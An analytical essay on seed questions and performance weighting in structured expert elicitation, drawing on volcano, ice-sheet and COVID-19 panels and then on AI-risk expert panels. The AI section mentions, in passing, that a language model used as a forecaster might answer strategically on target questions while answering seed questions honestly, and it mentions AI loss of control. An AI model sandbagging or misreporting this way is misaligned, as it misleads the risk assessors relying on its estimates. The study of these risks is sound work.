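Short-term forecasts also leave some of the most important target questions untested. In May 2020 the American panel forecast the daily number of cases in Texas in mid-June. Its median was 1,358 if the state kept loosening its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas kept loosening them, and the first figure was 23 percent off. A governor deciding whether to reopen would have wanted to know the difference between the two figures, but nobody could check that difference because Texas followed only one of the two policies.

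### The case for leaving seeds out

The obvious reason to omit seeds in an emergency is lack of time. Ten seeds would have made a six-question survey more than twice as long for each new participant, and McAndrew and Reich stress that every forecast takes minutes from busy people. Seeds can be written quickly, though, and the English schools study had seven relevant ones ready within weeks of a government announcement. The hastily written questions on Montserrat are a better argument for omission, because poor seeds can shift weight between experts for reasons that have little to do with the hazard.

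Equal weights also protect a panel from giving too much weight to a poor forecaster. *Chimeric forecasting*, a later paper on combining human and model forecasts, describes the American pool as robust to poor individual predictions. Munday and colleagues likewise take their results as support for consulting a range of experts instead of a few of the most specialised or experienced. But under equal weights, an expert who is badly wrong every week keeps the same influence as everyone else.

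Swallow and colleagues were more worried about judgements that nobody had elicited properly. They write that most, if not all, of the expert judgements in British COVID-19 models were informal and untested, with undocumented sources and no adequate account of the uncertainty. They want modellers to use structured elicitation but do not insist on seed questions. They describe the Classical Model and two methods that rely on discussion, and call for guidelines on which method suits which kind of question.

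One of these alternatives is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert makes a private estimate. The group then sees the estimates and discusses why they differ, and each expert privately makes a second one. The analyst averages the second estimates, usually with equal weights. In a June talk, *Lessons from structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, McBride (2020) presented the method as a way to support decisions when data are scarce and time is short, and considered how it might help with COVID-19. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had blamed the slow uptake of structured methods on a lack of examples that worked under such constraints.

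Discussion can correct misreadings of the target questions, a problem in several of the earlier panels that seed questions cannot fix. People who compare their first estimates may notice a misunderstanding before they give their final ones. Discussion is much less likely to reveal an error that everyone shares, such as the belief in March 2020 that tests were finding about one infection in ten.

Swallow and colleagues propose training facilitators and assembling panels of experts before the next emergency, so that they are ready to start at once. Such a panel could forecast ordinary outbreaks, which would give the organisers scores to use on the first day of a new one, but those scores might not predict how well the experts forecast an unfamiliar disease. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* cites earlier work in which pooled human forecasts beat computer models on two American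 flu seasons, while a comparable approach did worse than the models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that was then spreading through the Americas. Swallow and colleagues call the relevance of a previous disease to a new one "questionable", and say that experts who reason from it should express high uncertainty.

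## Whether the seed questions tested the right skill

Nearly all the organisers described so far used seed questions about ordinary events to weight experts' opinions about rare ones. They gave four justifications: that the seeds covered the same subject as the target questions, that they measured skill at stating uncertainty, that they required the same kind of reasoning, and that an imperfect test was better than none. These claims need different evidence, because an expert may know the subject and still be bad at estimating probabilities.

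The table compares the panels. "Implied" means that the reason is an inference from the questions the organisers chose.

| Panel | Seeds | Source of the seeds | Closeness to the targets | Case for relevance | Targets checked later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montserrat volcano, from 1995 | Apparently 5 | Worldwide eruption deaths, cost of an evacuation | Low | Stated: they test reasoning, not scholarship | Yes, 110 pooled forecasts |
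| La Réunion volcano, 2021 | 16, one dropped | Mostly the same island and volcano | High in place, low in type of eruption | Implied: shared subject | No, the eruption was imaginary |
| Kolumbo volcano, 2023 | 20, one dropped | Mostly eruptions elsewhere | High for some quantities, low for probabilities | Implied: similar volcanoes and processes | No |
| Ice sheets, 2010 and 2012 | 4 | Probably recent measurements of the ice | Same ice, ordinary conditions | Stated: a check on experts where nobody can check the models | No |
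| Ice sheets, 2018 | 16 | Glaciology measurements | Moderate for melting, low for collapse | Stated: unfamiliar combinations of known facts | No |
| Prion disease, 2008 and 2009 | 14, two dropped in 2009 | Unpublished | Unknown | Unclear | No |
| English primary schools, 2020 | 7 | Facts about schools | High | Stated: the experts' own subject | Yes, attendance |
| American COVID-19 survey, 2020 | None | | | | Yes, 48 of 73 questions |

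### Shared subject matter

The organisers on La Réunion, in the English schools and in the ice-sheet panels relied heavily on seed questions sharing the subject matter of the target questions, as did the Kolumbo team for most of its seeds. The experiment with technical teachers supports this approach up to a point, because it suggests that seeds on general knowledge would reward the wrong people.

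A seed question can be in the right field and still test the wrong skill. The Kolumbo seed question about extreme values in a database of silica measurements concerned the right kind of rock but tested almost nothing the panel needed. The usual classification sorts seeds by field and date, but not by whether the same process produces the answers to the seed and target questions, which matters a great deal when the target has no precedent. School attendance in June, for example, depends on much the same parents and teachers as attendance in May. Lava runs downhill through a town much as it does inside a caldera, so the La Réunion seeds about past eruptions probably had some bearing on how fast the imaginary flow would advance. By contrast, snowfall and the failure of ice cliffs both belong to glaciology but have little else in common.

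Hanea and Nane write that researchers do not yet know how well experts can extrapolate their knowledge to questions from adjacent fields. For an event without precedent, even a seed question from the right field may only be adjacent to the one experts must answer about the event.

### Skill at stating uncertainty

Aspinall defended the Montserrat questions as a test of judgement. Similarly, when experts protest that a colleague knows more, Cooke and Goossens recommend replying that the people with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes not the best at stating their uncertainty. They met an extreme case in the study of nuclear accidents. The institutes that had built the models of how radioactive material moves through soil, plants and animals could not supply a single expert who could state the uncertainty in the models' coefficients.

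Poor calibration is common among experts. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to a review of panels held since 2006, reports that only 140 of 530 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. Organisers therefore have good reason to test calibration, but experts who are well calibrated on one task may not be on another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The 2018 ice-sheet panel needed both skills, but its organisers scored the experts only on the percentiles.

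Experts may also score well without special insight. In one of the panels that Cooke and Goossens review, nine financial experts estimated at the end of each day where the Amsterdam stock exchange would open the next morning. Their ranges were very well calibrated, but their predictions were no better than the historical average. Anyone can give well-calibrated ranges if past data provide a reliable average and a typical spread. No such record exists for the collapse of an ice sheet, so experts who earned a high weight by knowing when to rely on the record could not use that skill there.

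### Unfamiliar combinations of facts

The briefing note for the 2018 ice-sheet panel recommended seed questions that combine past data in unfamiliar ways. The two Kolumbo questions about ash-dispersal models worked similarly. Such questions are easier to defend as a test of the right skill than questions that only share the targets' subject matter, because they don't reward memory and they require experts to combine several uncertain quantities, as the targets do.

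The reasoning still differs in one respect. To estimate how much ice Iceland's glaciers lost in a particular year, a glaciologist might combine the area of the ice, the weather that summer and the usual rate of melting. To estimate West Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 2200, the same person has to combine many more such quantities and also judge whether ice cliffs will start to collapse. The seed question gives practice in combining quantities but not in making that judgement, which may determine the upper end of the expert's range.

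An organiser could write seed questions that come closer to testing the right skill. Experts might read a description of an unnamed glacier up to the year before it suddenly sped up, along with descriptions of several glaciers that never did, and judge how likely each was to speed up. Jakobshavn Isbrae is too famous to use, but less well-known glaciers might work. Such questions would test whether an expert can tell when the usual pattern is about to break. Experts would answer with probabilities instead of percentiles, so these seeds would suit target questions that also ask for probabilities.

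### An imperfect check

In their 2021 interview with Cooke, *Building on Foundations*, Nane and Hanea suggest that the biggest criticism of his method may be that the seed questions are unrepresentative. Cooke answers that it is "just a bald assumption" to claim that seeds cannot represent the targets, and that scientists should look at the evidence for and against this claim. Bamber and colleagues reasoned similarly about ice sheets when they argued that experts can be tested where models cannot.

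Seed questions can expose a bad panel. Cooke and Goossens describe four experts on the movement of radioactive material through soil who answered 31 seed questions. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had chosen both the experts and the questions. All the experts scored badly, and so did every combination of their answers, with a statistical accuracy of about 0.0001. Re-examining the data produced no explanation except a small panel and bad luck. Without the seed questions, the sponsor would have received the same estimates with no warning that they might be unreliable.

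This is a reason to ask seed questions, but analysts don't have to weight the experts by their answers. They can score the equally weighted combination of the experts' judgments on the same seeds, and Cooke and Goossens accept that there is no scientific objection to using it if its calibration is acceptable. In the 2018 ice-sheet panel, its calibration met the usual standard of 0.05.

How much to rely on the weights depends on how likely the seeds are to be relevant. Suppose a decision-maker gives a probability r to the seeds being a fair guide to the targets, and would weight the experts equally if they are not. The rules of probability then give

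combined forecast = r × performance-weighted forecast + (1 − r) × equally weighted forecast.

A and B, the two imaginary experts, have ten seeds each and equal information scores. Performance weighting gives A 99.8 percent of the weight, or 460 times as much as B. If r is 0.5, A should receive about 75 percent, three times B's share. If r is 0.9, A should receive about 18 times as much as B. A ratio of 460 to 1 is justified only if the decision-maker is practically certain that the seeds are relevant.

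On Montserrat, lowering the power of the test had a similar effect, but Aspinall did not base the setting on an estimate of r. Estimating r would be hard, but a rough figure that the organisers had to defend would be more informative than the current practice of publishing weights calculated as if r were 1.

### Predicting seeds from other seeds

Most of the general evidence for performance weighting comes from the collection of past panels that Cooke and Goossens began at Delft. In their review of 45 panels, performance weighting had a better combined score (accuracy multiplied by information) than equal weighting in 44. But the analysts scored the results on the same questions they had used to set the weights and, usually, the cut-off, which gives performance weighting a large advantage.

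Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, removed the head start by holding back some seed questions in 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. For a panel with ten seeds, they set the weights with eight, scored the weighted combination on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. They compared the average score with that of equal weighting on the same held-back questions. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be about 0.001. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weighting did better in 42.

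Performance weighting's advantage in these scores comes from narrower ranges. Across the 49 panels, the average statistical accuracy on held-back seeds was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting had about twice the information score of equal weighting, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. A firm that wants a usable estimate may accept slightly worse calibration for narrower ranges, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall may care more about avoiding surprises, and equal weighting did slightly better on that criterion.

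There is also some evidence that performance weighting improves the estimates themselves. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier study by Eggstaff and colleagues, who split the seed questions in 62 panels in every possible way, which produced 75 million predictions of held-back answers. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 percent of these predictions. The predictions overlap heavily because they reuse the same 62 panels, but the result is consistent enough to take seriously.

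The record is more mixed for the kinds of hazard in the table of panels. Nine of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels concerned volcanoes, other geological hazards, ice sheets or unfamiliar infections. The next table gives the ratio of performance weighting's score to equal weighting's score on held-back seeds, so a number below 1 means equal weighting did better.

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
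| XMRV, the mouse-related virus | 14 | 15 | 2.96 |
| Volcano on Tristan da Cunha | 18 | 17 | 2.57 |
| Earthquakes in Canterbury, New Zealand | 12 | 14 | 1.50 |
| Chronic wasting disease, additional factors | 10 | 13 | 1.20 |
| Geological hazards to nuclear waste in Japan | 21 | 16 | 1.18 |
| Icelandic fissure eruptions | 14 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Ice sheets, panel with 11 seeds | 10 | 11 | 0.88 |
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, Italy | 14 | 16 | 0.84 |
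| Chronic wasting disease, transmission to humans | 14 | 10 | 0.68 |

In all nine, performance weighting did better than equal weighting on the seeds that set the weights. In four of them it did worse on the held-back seeds, compared with three of the other 24 panels, which covered subjects such as air traffic control and health insurance. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the weights are less dependable for these hazards. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who finds such a reversal might choose equal weights for that study.

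Such results also depend on correct software. Flandoli and colleagues had earlier tested the panel on Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei by holding back half of its 16 seed questions, and they found performance weighting slightly ahead of equal weighting, by 0.377 to 0.365. Cooke reports that their program contained errors. A corrected calculation gave 0.231 for performance weighting and 0.380 for equal weighting.

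Cooke and his co-authors recalculated the expert weights for the 2018 ice-sheet panel using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 of its 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight went from none to all of the weight depending on which three questions were left out. This test used an optimised cut-off, whereas the published estimates kept eight experts. Even so, the result fits poorly with the description of the scores as "extremely robust", which was based on removing only one seed at a time. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but does not validate any particular combination of experts.

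Colson and Cooke also looked for features of a panel that predicted how well the weights worked. Neither the number of seeds nor the number of experts had a measurable effect on the comparison with equal weighting. The clearest predictor was the statistical accuracy of the best expert, which makes sense because weighting cannot favor a good expert if the panel has none. They did not classify the seeds by type, so their results cannot show whether questions from the experts' own field work better than adjacent ones, or whether reasoning questions work better than factual ones. Hanea and Nane recommend that every study publish its questions and report the type of each seed, which would let researchers make these comparisons.

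Another limit of cross-validation is that it shows only whether experts who did well on some seeds do well on others. The same organisers wrote both sets, usually from similar sources, and the experts usually answered them in the same session. In an ice-sheet panel, both sets describe ice that somebody has already measured. Dividing the seeds differently or running more panels of the same kind would not reveal whether an expert understands ice-sheet collapse especially well or seriously misunderstands it. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a true test would require observing the targets, which is rarely possible.

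### Skill or luck

Seed questions can't identify the better experts if the differences between their scores are mostly luck. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke call this possibility the random expert hypothesis, and they devised a test of it in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*. The analyst shuffles a real panel's answers to each seed question among its members, so an artificial expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the real experts differ only by luck, performance should vary as much in the artificial panels as in the real one.

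Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 shuffled versions of each of the 49 panels. By chance, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should rank in the top 5 percent of its shuffled versions for two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so for 20. The lowest scores in real panels were also much worse than shuffling could explain. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis may hold in about a fifth of panels, but they overwhelmingly reject it for the collection as a whole.

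This is strong evidence that something about individual experts persists from one seed question to the next, though it need not be general skill. If one expert applies the same mistaken belief to several seeds, shuffling spreads the resulting errors across the artificial experts, so the real panel will contain a worse record than the artificial ones. An expert who was tired or in a hurry throughout the session would produce the same effect. Cooke and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that if the differences arose from circumstances peculiar to the seed questions, the cross-validation results might not extend to the targets.

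They also go too far in arguing that anyone who thinks equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting must accept the random expert hypothesis. Their reason is that shuffling does not change an equally weighted forecast. But a person can believe that experts really differ and still prefer equal weights, because ten or sixteen seeds may be too few to measure the differences well, or because the differences may not carry over to the targets. The second reason matters more for hazards without precedent, and the test does not address it.

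### Panels whose targets became known

Of the panels that Cooke and Goossens discuss, the property investment study comes closest to a direct test. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 seeds and 15 targets about office rents, and one portfolio manager received all the weight. Once the real rents were available, Cooke and Goossens scored the seeds and targets together. The manager had a statistical accuracy of 0.33, against 0.06 for equal weighting (another table in the same review gives 0.82 and 0.005). But the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the true rents.

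This is encouraging for performance weighting, but the scores cover both the targets and the questions used to select the manager. The targets were also rents in the same market as the seeds, at nearly the same time. Good results there are weak evidence that seed questions would work when the targets lie beyond a threshold that nobody has seen an ice sheet cross.

The Montserrat and schools panels had both seed scores and known outcomes, but the published comparisons cover only the pooled forecasts. McAndrew and Reich did compare individual experts in the American COVID-19 survey, using earlier forecasts in place of seed questions, and found that earlier accuracy predicted later accuracy poorly.

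Colson and Cooke point to a more successful case, the Good Judgment Project, which chose its "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 volunteers and in effect gave no weight to about 98 percent of them. But it selected them on the same kind of question they went on to answer. None of the panels on volcanoes, ice sheets or new infections has published a comparison of experts' seed scores with their individual answers to target questions of a different kind, although the panels' weights depend on that comparison.

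### The critics and Cooke's replies

Robert Clemen called for a test on held-back questions in a 2008 comment on Cooke's method. As Colson and Cooke recount, he took 14 panels, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 panels. If the methods were equally good, performance weighting would do better in at least nine about 21 percent of the time.

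Cooke replies that removing one seed question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and he illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80 percent chance, and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, a simple scheme that weights the experts by the probability they gave the results would weight them equally and forecast a 50 percent chance of heads. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert receives four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32 percent chance. Removing a head instead gives that head the same 32 percent chance.

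The bias is real, because the missing result always goes against the new weights, whereas fresh tosses of a fair coin would do so only half the time. But equal weighting would still do better in this example, because it gives every outcome 50 percent. The other forecast gives 68 percent to half the outcomes and 32 percent to the rest, a geometric average of about 47 percent. Cooke's example also shows how easily a single observation can unbalance the weights. In the interview with Nane and Hanea, he credits Clemen's criticism with prompting the later work on cross-validation.

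Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. Cooke's response, published under the same title, objects that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on expert performance. Those data do answer the criticism about reliability, which is whether a measure gives consistent results. The shuffling test indicates that in most panels seed scores are consistent enough to be more than luck. But the data contain very little about validity, which here means whether seed scores capture the quality of an expert's answers to the targets.

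M. Granger Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, warns that combining experts' judgments does not always make sense. If experts disagree about how the world works, it may be better to run the analysis separately with each view and see whether the decision changes. This advice suits the ice-sheet panels. If one expert expects a threshold and another does not, the average of their forecasts may describe a future that neither considers likely, and a planner could learn more from seeing what sea wall each forecast would require.

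Cooke and Goossens had already allowed for studies that only survey the range of opinion, but they treat this as a different aim from producing one distribution that a group can adopt. The distinction is fair, since someone who must choose a single height for the wall eventually has to weigh the experts. Morgan's approach delays that weighing until the consequences are visible. Organisers who follow it can still use seed questions by publishing each expert's score beside their forecast.

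In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan (2019) prefers a facilitated discussion in which the experts try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them. In the interview with Nane and Hanea, Cooke responds to a question he attributes to O'Hagan: if the "rational consensus" is a subjective probability, whose is it? Cooke answers that it belongs to any rational person whose preferences match it. This is correct but does not help much, because any subjective probability can be rational in this sense, as Cooke says elsewhere in the interview. The same answer would justify equal weights, or the worst expert's forecast, just as well.

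He has a better answer to Nane and Hanea's complaint that the Classical Model mixes incompatible approaches to probability. He compares the model to a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but cannot be derived from them, and whose designers have to consider many other things. On this view, people should judge the method by how well it performs. That is reasonable for office rents. But for the sea level in 2300, people can measure performance only on the seed questions, so the argument again depends on whether those questions are relevant.

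Cooke also asks why practitioners of the Sheffield method, the form of facilitated discussion associated with O'Hagan, do not check their results against observations. They could do so without weighting individual experts. The group could answer seed questions together after its discussion, and the organisers could score the agreed ranges as they would an individual expert's. The scores would have the same problem of relevance as any other seed scores, but they would show whether discussion had left the group overconfident about measurable quantities.

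## What the precedents suggest for experts on advanced AI

Much like the panels on volcanoes and ice sheets, researchers who ask experts about advanced AI already use private estimates, stated ranges and facilitated discussion, but they have seldom used scores to decide whose estimates count for more.

### How AI panels treat their experts

In the most detailed study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for the research organisation SaferAI. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. One of the two benchmarks, Cybench,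 has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between two rounds of estimates. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, the team asked each expert for up to 50 estimates per round, with a range and reasons for each. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented experts.

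Murray and colleagues gave each expert the same weight when they combined the human answers. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), includes simple calibration exercises as preparation, but experts' results on them did not affect the weights.

The team did check one aspect of the experts' uncertainty, "coherence to consensus", which is the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group average. An expert who gives wide ranges when disagreeing with colleagues and narrow ones when agreeing gets a high value. The nine experts' values ran from 0.08 to 0.8. This measures how experts respond to disagreement, and Murray and colleagues note that all of them might be far from the truth. It would be a bad basis for weighting experts, because confident outliers score low, and one or two outliers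 probably kept the American COVID-19 pool from a miss in mid-March.

When experts are weighted equally, the result also depends heavily on who is recruited. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two panels estimated the chance that someone with an AI system's help would succeed in developing malware. Their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across five tasks.

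SaferAI's researchers want more calibration than they have managed so far. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured elicitation "with calibration" and lists calibrated expert judgement among the tasks for future work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, explains why progress is slow. Analysts can check a flood risk model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented.

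The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, relies more on track records. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had qualified through their accuracy on earlier questions, so the institute had in effect selected nearly half the participants by a seed score, though on quite different subjects. In another project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" participants, all domain experts, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent.

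An organiser who gave those two forecasts equal weight would get a combined forecast of about 10 percent. If one side received 460 times the weight of the other, as A did over B in the ten-seed example, the result would be 20 percent or 0.16 percent, depending on which side it was. The choice of seeds did not matter this much in any ice-sheet or volcano panel.

### Language models as experts

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) comes closest to using seed questions. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of their colleagues' reasons and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models, each playing five characters, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. To check whether the estimates could be trusted, they tested the models on "verifiable proxies", which are effectively seed questions.

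For each proxy, Lorenz and Fritz removed one published result from a table of AI systems' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. Lorenz and Fritz treat failure on such proxies as disqualifying, so they use the seed questions to decide who belongs on the panel, not how much weight each member gets.

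The models did much worse at stating their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, but users of a risk model need ranges they can trust. An expert whose best guesses were good but whose ranges were too narrow would score badly in the Classical Model.

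On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the missing system was better than every system in the table. This is the relevant case for advanced AI, because the target questions are usually about systems more capable than any yet tested.

Lorenz and Fritz also put the 2018 ice-sheet questions to the models. For 2050 under high warming, both gave medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Good scores on cybersecurity proxies evidently didn't ensure that the models would agree with each other or with the human panel about ice sheets, though the panel may be the one in error.

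Language models would let organisers ask thousands of seed questions at almost no cost, far more than a human panel could answer. But their answers may vary too little for performance weighting to be useful. In one of the cyber studies, different characters played by the same model differed by only 2.4 points on average in the first round and 0.5 points after discussion. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose dangers they are meant to measure. A sufficiently capable model might notice this and answer strategically, and it could do so on the target questions while answering every seed question honestly.

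### Other events as analogues

The organisers of the earlier panels used four seed-question designs that a panel of human experts on AI could copy. The table gives an invented seed question and target question for each.

| Design | Possible seed | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Similar events elsewhere (Kolumbo) | Days that a particular hospital group needed to restore its systems after ransomware | Days that a region's hospitals would need after an AI system attacked them all at once |
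| Unfamiliar combinations of data (ice sheets) | An unpublished AI system's success rate on the hardest third of a benchmark, given its overall score and other systems' full results | Successful attacks a year once AI can solve every task in the benchmark |
| Dividing the problem (English schools) | An insurer's median ransomware payout last quarter, for people who handle claims | Median payout when attackers have a much stronger AI system |
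| Repeated short-term forecasts (COVID-19) | The best score on a named benchmark in three months' time | Whether AI will do most AI research by 2030 |

The Kolumbo organisers could draw seed questions from eruptions worldwide, but an AI panel has no comparable catalogue of catastrophes. Its organisers would have to use computer worms, ransomware and failures of automated systems that involved little or no AI. Jackson and colleagues found cybersecurity the best documented of the fields they considered, but even there, sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and databases seldom record whether the attackers used AI. Disputed damage figures make bad seed questions because an expert's judgements can be given less weight if the expert trusted the wrong report. Jackson and colleagues also note that there are no historical analogues for loss of control, where an AI system escapes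 its operators' authority.

Volcanologists also have a theory of why one eruption resembles another. Kick'em Jenny is a fair comparison for Kolumbo because both are submarine volcanoes where magma meets seawater. AI researchers have no theory that settles which past events resemble an AI catastrophe, and they often disagree about which comparison to use. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a group of worried experts who were swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while sceptics pointed out that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Seed questions about the spread of electricity would suit people who have studied slow change, and questions about extinctions would suit people who have studied the other precedent, so an organiser could hardly choose between them without taking a side.

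The hospital question avoids some of this because recovery depends on backups, staff and suppliers, whoever the attacker is. An organiser could reasonably use experts' answers to such seed questions to weight their estimates of recovery times, but should not apply the same weights to their estimates of the chance that the attack happens.

### Unfamiliar combinations of AI data

AI has plenty of recorded data. New systems appear every few months, and their developers and outside testers publish scores on many benchmarks. An organiser can withhold one score and ask experts to estimate it, or ask for a quantity that nobody has yet calculated from the published scores, as Lorenz and Fritz did for language models.

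However, facts about AI go out of date quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks in 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55 percent. The Montserrat organisers used the same five questions for a decade, but a set of AI seeds from 2024 would now test whether people remember obsolete systems. Specialists also follow new results closely, so organisers would need unpublished scores, and would usually need help from the developers or testers to get them. Staff who had seen the scores would have to skip those questions.

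Benchmark scores are also an incomplete guide to harm. Jackson and colleagues write that most evaluations aim for reproducible comparisons under controlled conditions, while a risk model must account for what happens when defenders fight back. An expert could predict every score without knowing how many criminals would use the system.

As with ice sheets, a threshold may lie between the recorded data and the target. Murray and colleagues found that the language models' explanations often included narrow bottlenecks that, once passed, would make attackers much more effective. In a scenario about large infrastructure, according to the explanations, current AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but a system able to solve the whole benchmark probably could. Seed questions based on existing systems could not distinguish between experts who disagree only about what happens beyond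 such a bottleneck.

### Dividing the problem among people who see each part

Like the organisers of the schools panel, Murray and colleagues divided their problem into parts that different people can observe, but they asked the same nine people about every part. An organiser could instead ask police analysts about the number of criminal groups, security testers about the chance of breaking in, and insurers about losses. Each group would answer seed questions drawn from its own records. Most of these would be domain predictions or retrodictions, which are the better classes of seed.

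None of these people observes how much AI adds, but uplift studies can measure some of it by comparing the performance of participants given an AI system with that of participants working without one. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of such studies with the estimates in a risk model. They do not propose using the results as seeds, but the results would serve well. For example, before a trial of novice hackers ended, experts could predict how many more participants would complete the task with AI than without it. This seed has the same form as the target, concerns the same kind of effect, and has an answer that nobody could look up.

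The trial would still concern a current system, its participants would face no police or active defenders, and it would test only one part of the chain. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too, so errors in several estimates may go in the same direction. With ten factors, there are 45 pairs that might be linked. If an attack has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it succeeds 11 percent of the time if the steps are independent and 80 percent of the time if they all succeed or fail together. Correct estimates for every step could therefore still give a total that is wrong by a factor of seven. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, though those conditional estimates are harder to test with seed questions.

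The list of parts may become outdated. The number of attackers matters because skilled criminals are scarce. If an AI system can plan and carry out attacks alone, the number of attackers no longer limits the total, and even accurate police estimates of it would be of little use. The organisers in the English schools took a similar risk by counting only close contacts.

For loss of control, most of the people who see the parts work for AI developers. They know how often an internal system ignores an instruction and how quickly someone notices. They also have a commercial interest in the answer, much as head teachers had an interest in reporting that their own rules worked. Seed questions drawn from an independent audit of a developer's logs could test whether this interest makes their answers too optimistic, if the developer gave the auditors access.

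### Repeated forecasts

AI experts can be scored every few months, without the decades-long wait for an outcome that ice-sheet experts may face. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a new generation of forecasting tournaments that would keep "rigorous accountability for short-term accuracy" while also addressing existential risks. An AI panel could collect 30 or 40 resolved questions within a year, many more than the 16 seed questions for the ice sheets.

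But many of those questions would measure the same thing. If AI improves faster than an expert thinks, the expert will probably be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue all at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction based on the design effect, an idea from survey statistics. In the standard survey formula, N answers with a correlation of ρ between every pair carry as much information about their average as

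N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten seeds count as 1.8 and forty count as 1.95. An organiser who asked for another thirty benchmark forecasts would have gained almost nothing. Questions about regulation, accidents, adoption and wages would add more, because an expert could be wrong about the pace of research and right about those.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project with the 22 disputants suggests another way to choose questions. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their view of the long-run risk. Such questions are tied to the target, at least in the participants' judgment, but that doesn't make them good tests of skill, because a surprising event can change everyone's view without showing who reasons well. The answers also won't be available to anyone who wants to weight the experts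 before 2030.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best evidence so far on whether short-term forecasts could serve as seeds for questions about catastrophe. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on these questions with their views of the risks by 2100.

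People who forecast well up to 2025 were about as worried about 2100 as people who forecast badly. The correlations between forecasting accuracy and concern about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Short-run accuracy may still be a guide to long-run accuracy. Nobody knows the true risk for 2100, so this result can't show which participants are right about it. If accuracy and worry are unrelated, moderate performance weights would probably have left the pooled estimate about where it was. Steep weights would have moved it, but in whichever direction the few top scorers happened to lean. In the 2018 ice-sheet panel, by contrast, scores and forecasts were related, so the weights lowered the estimate.

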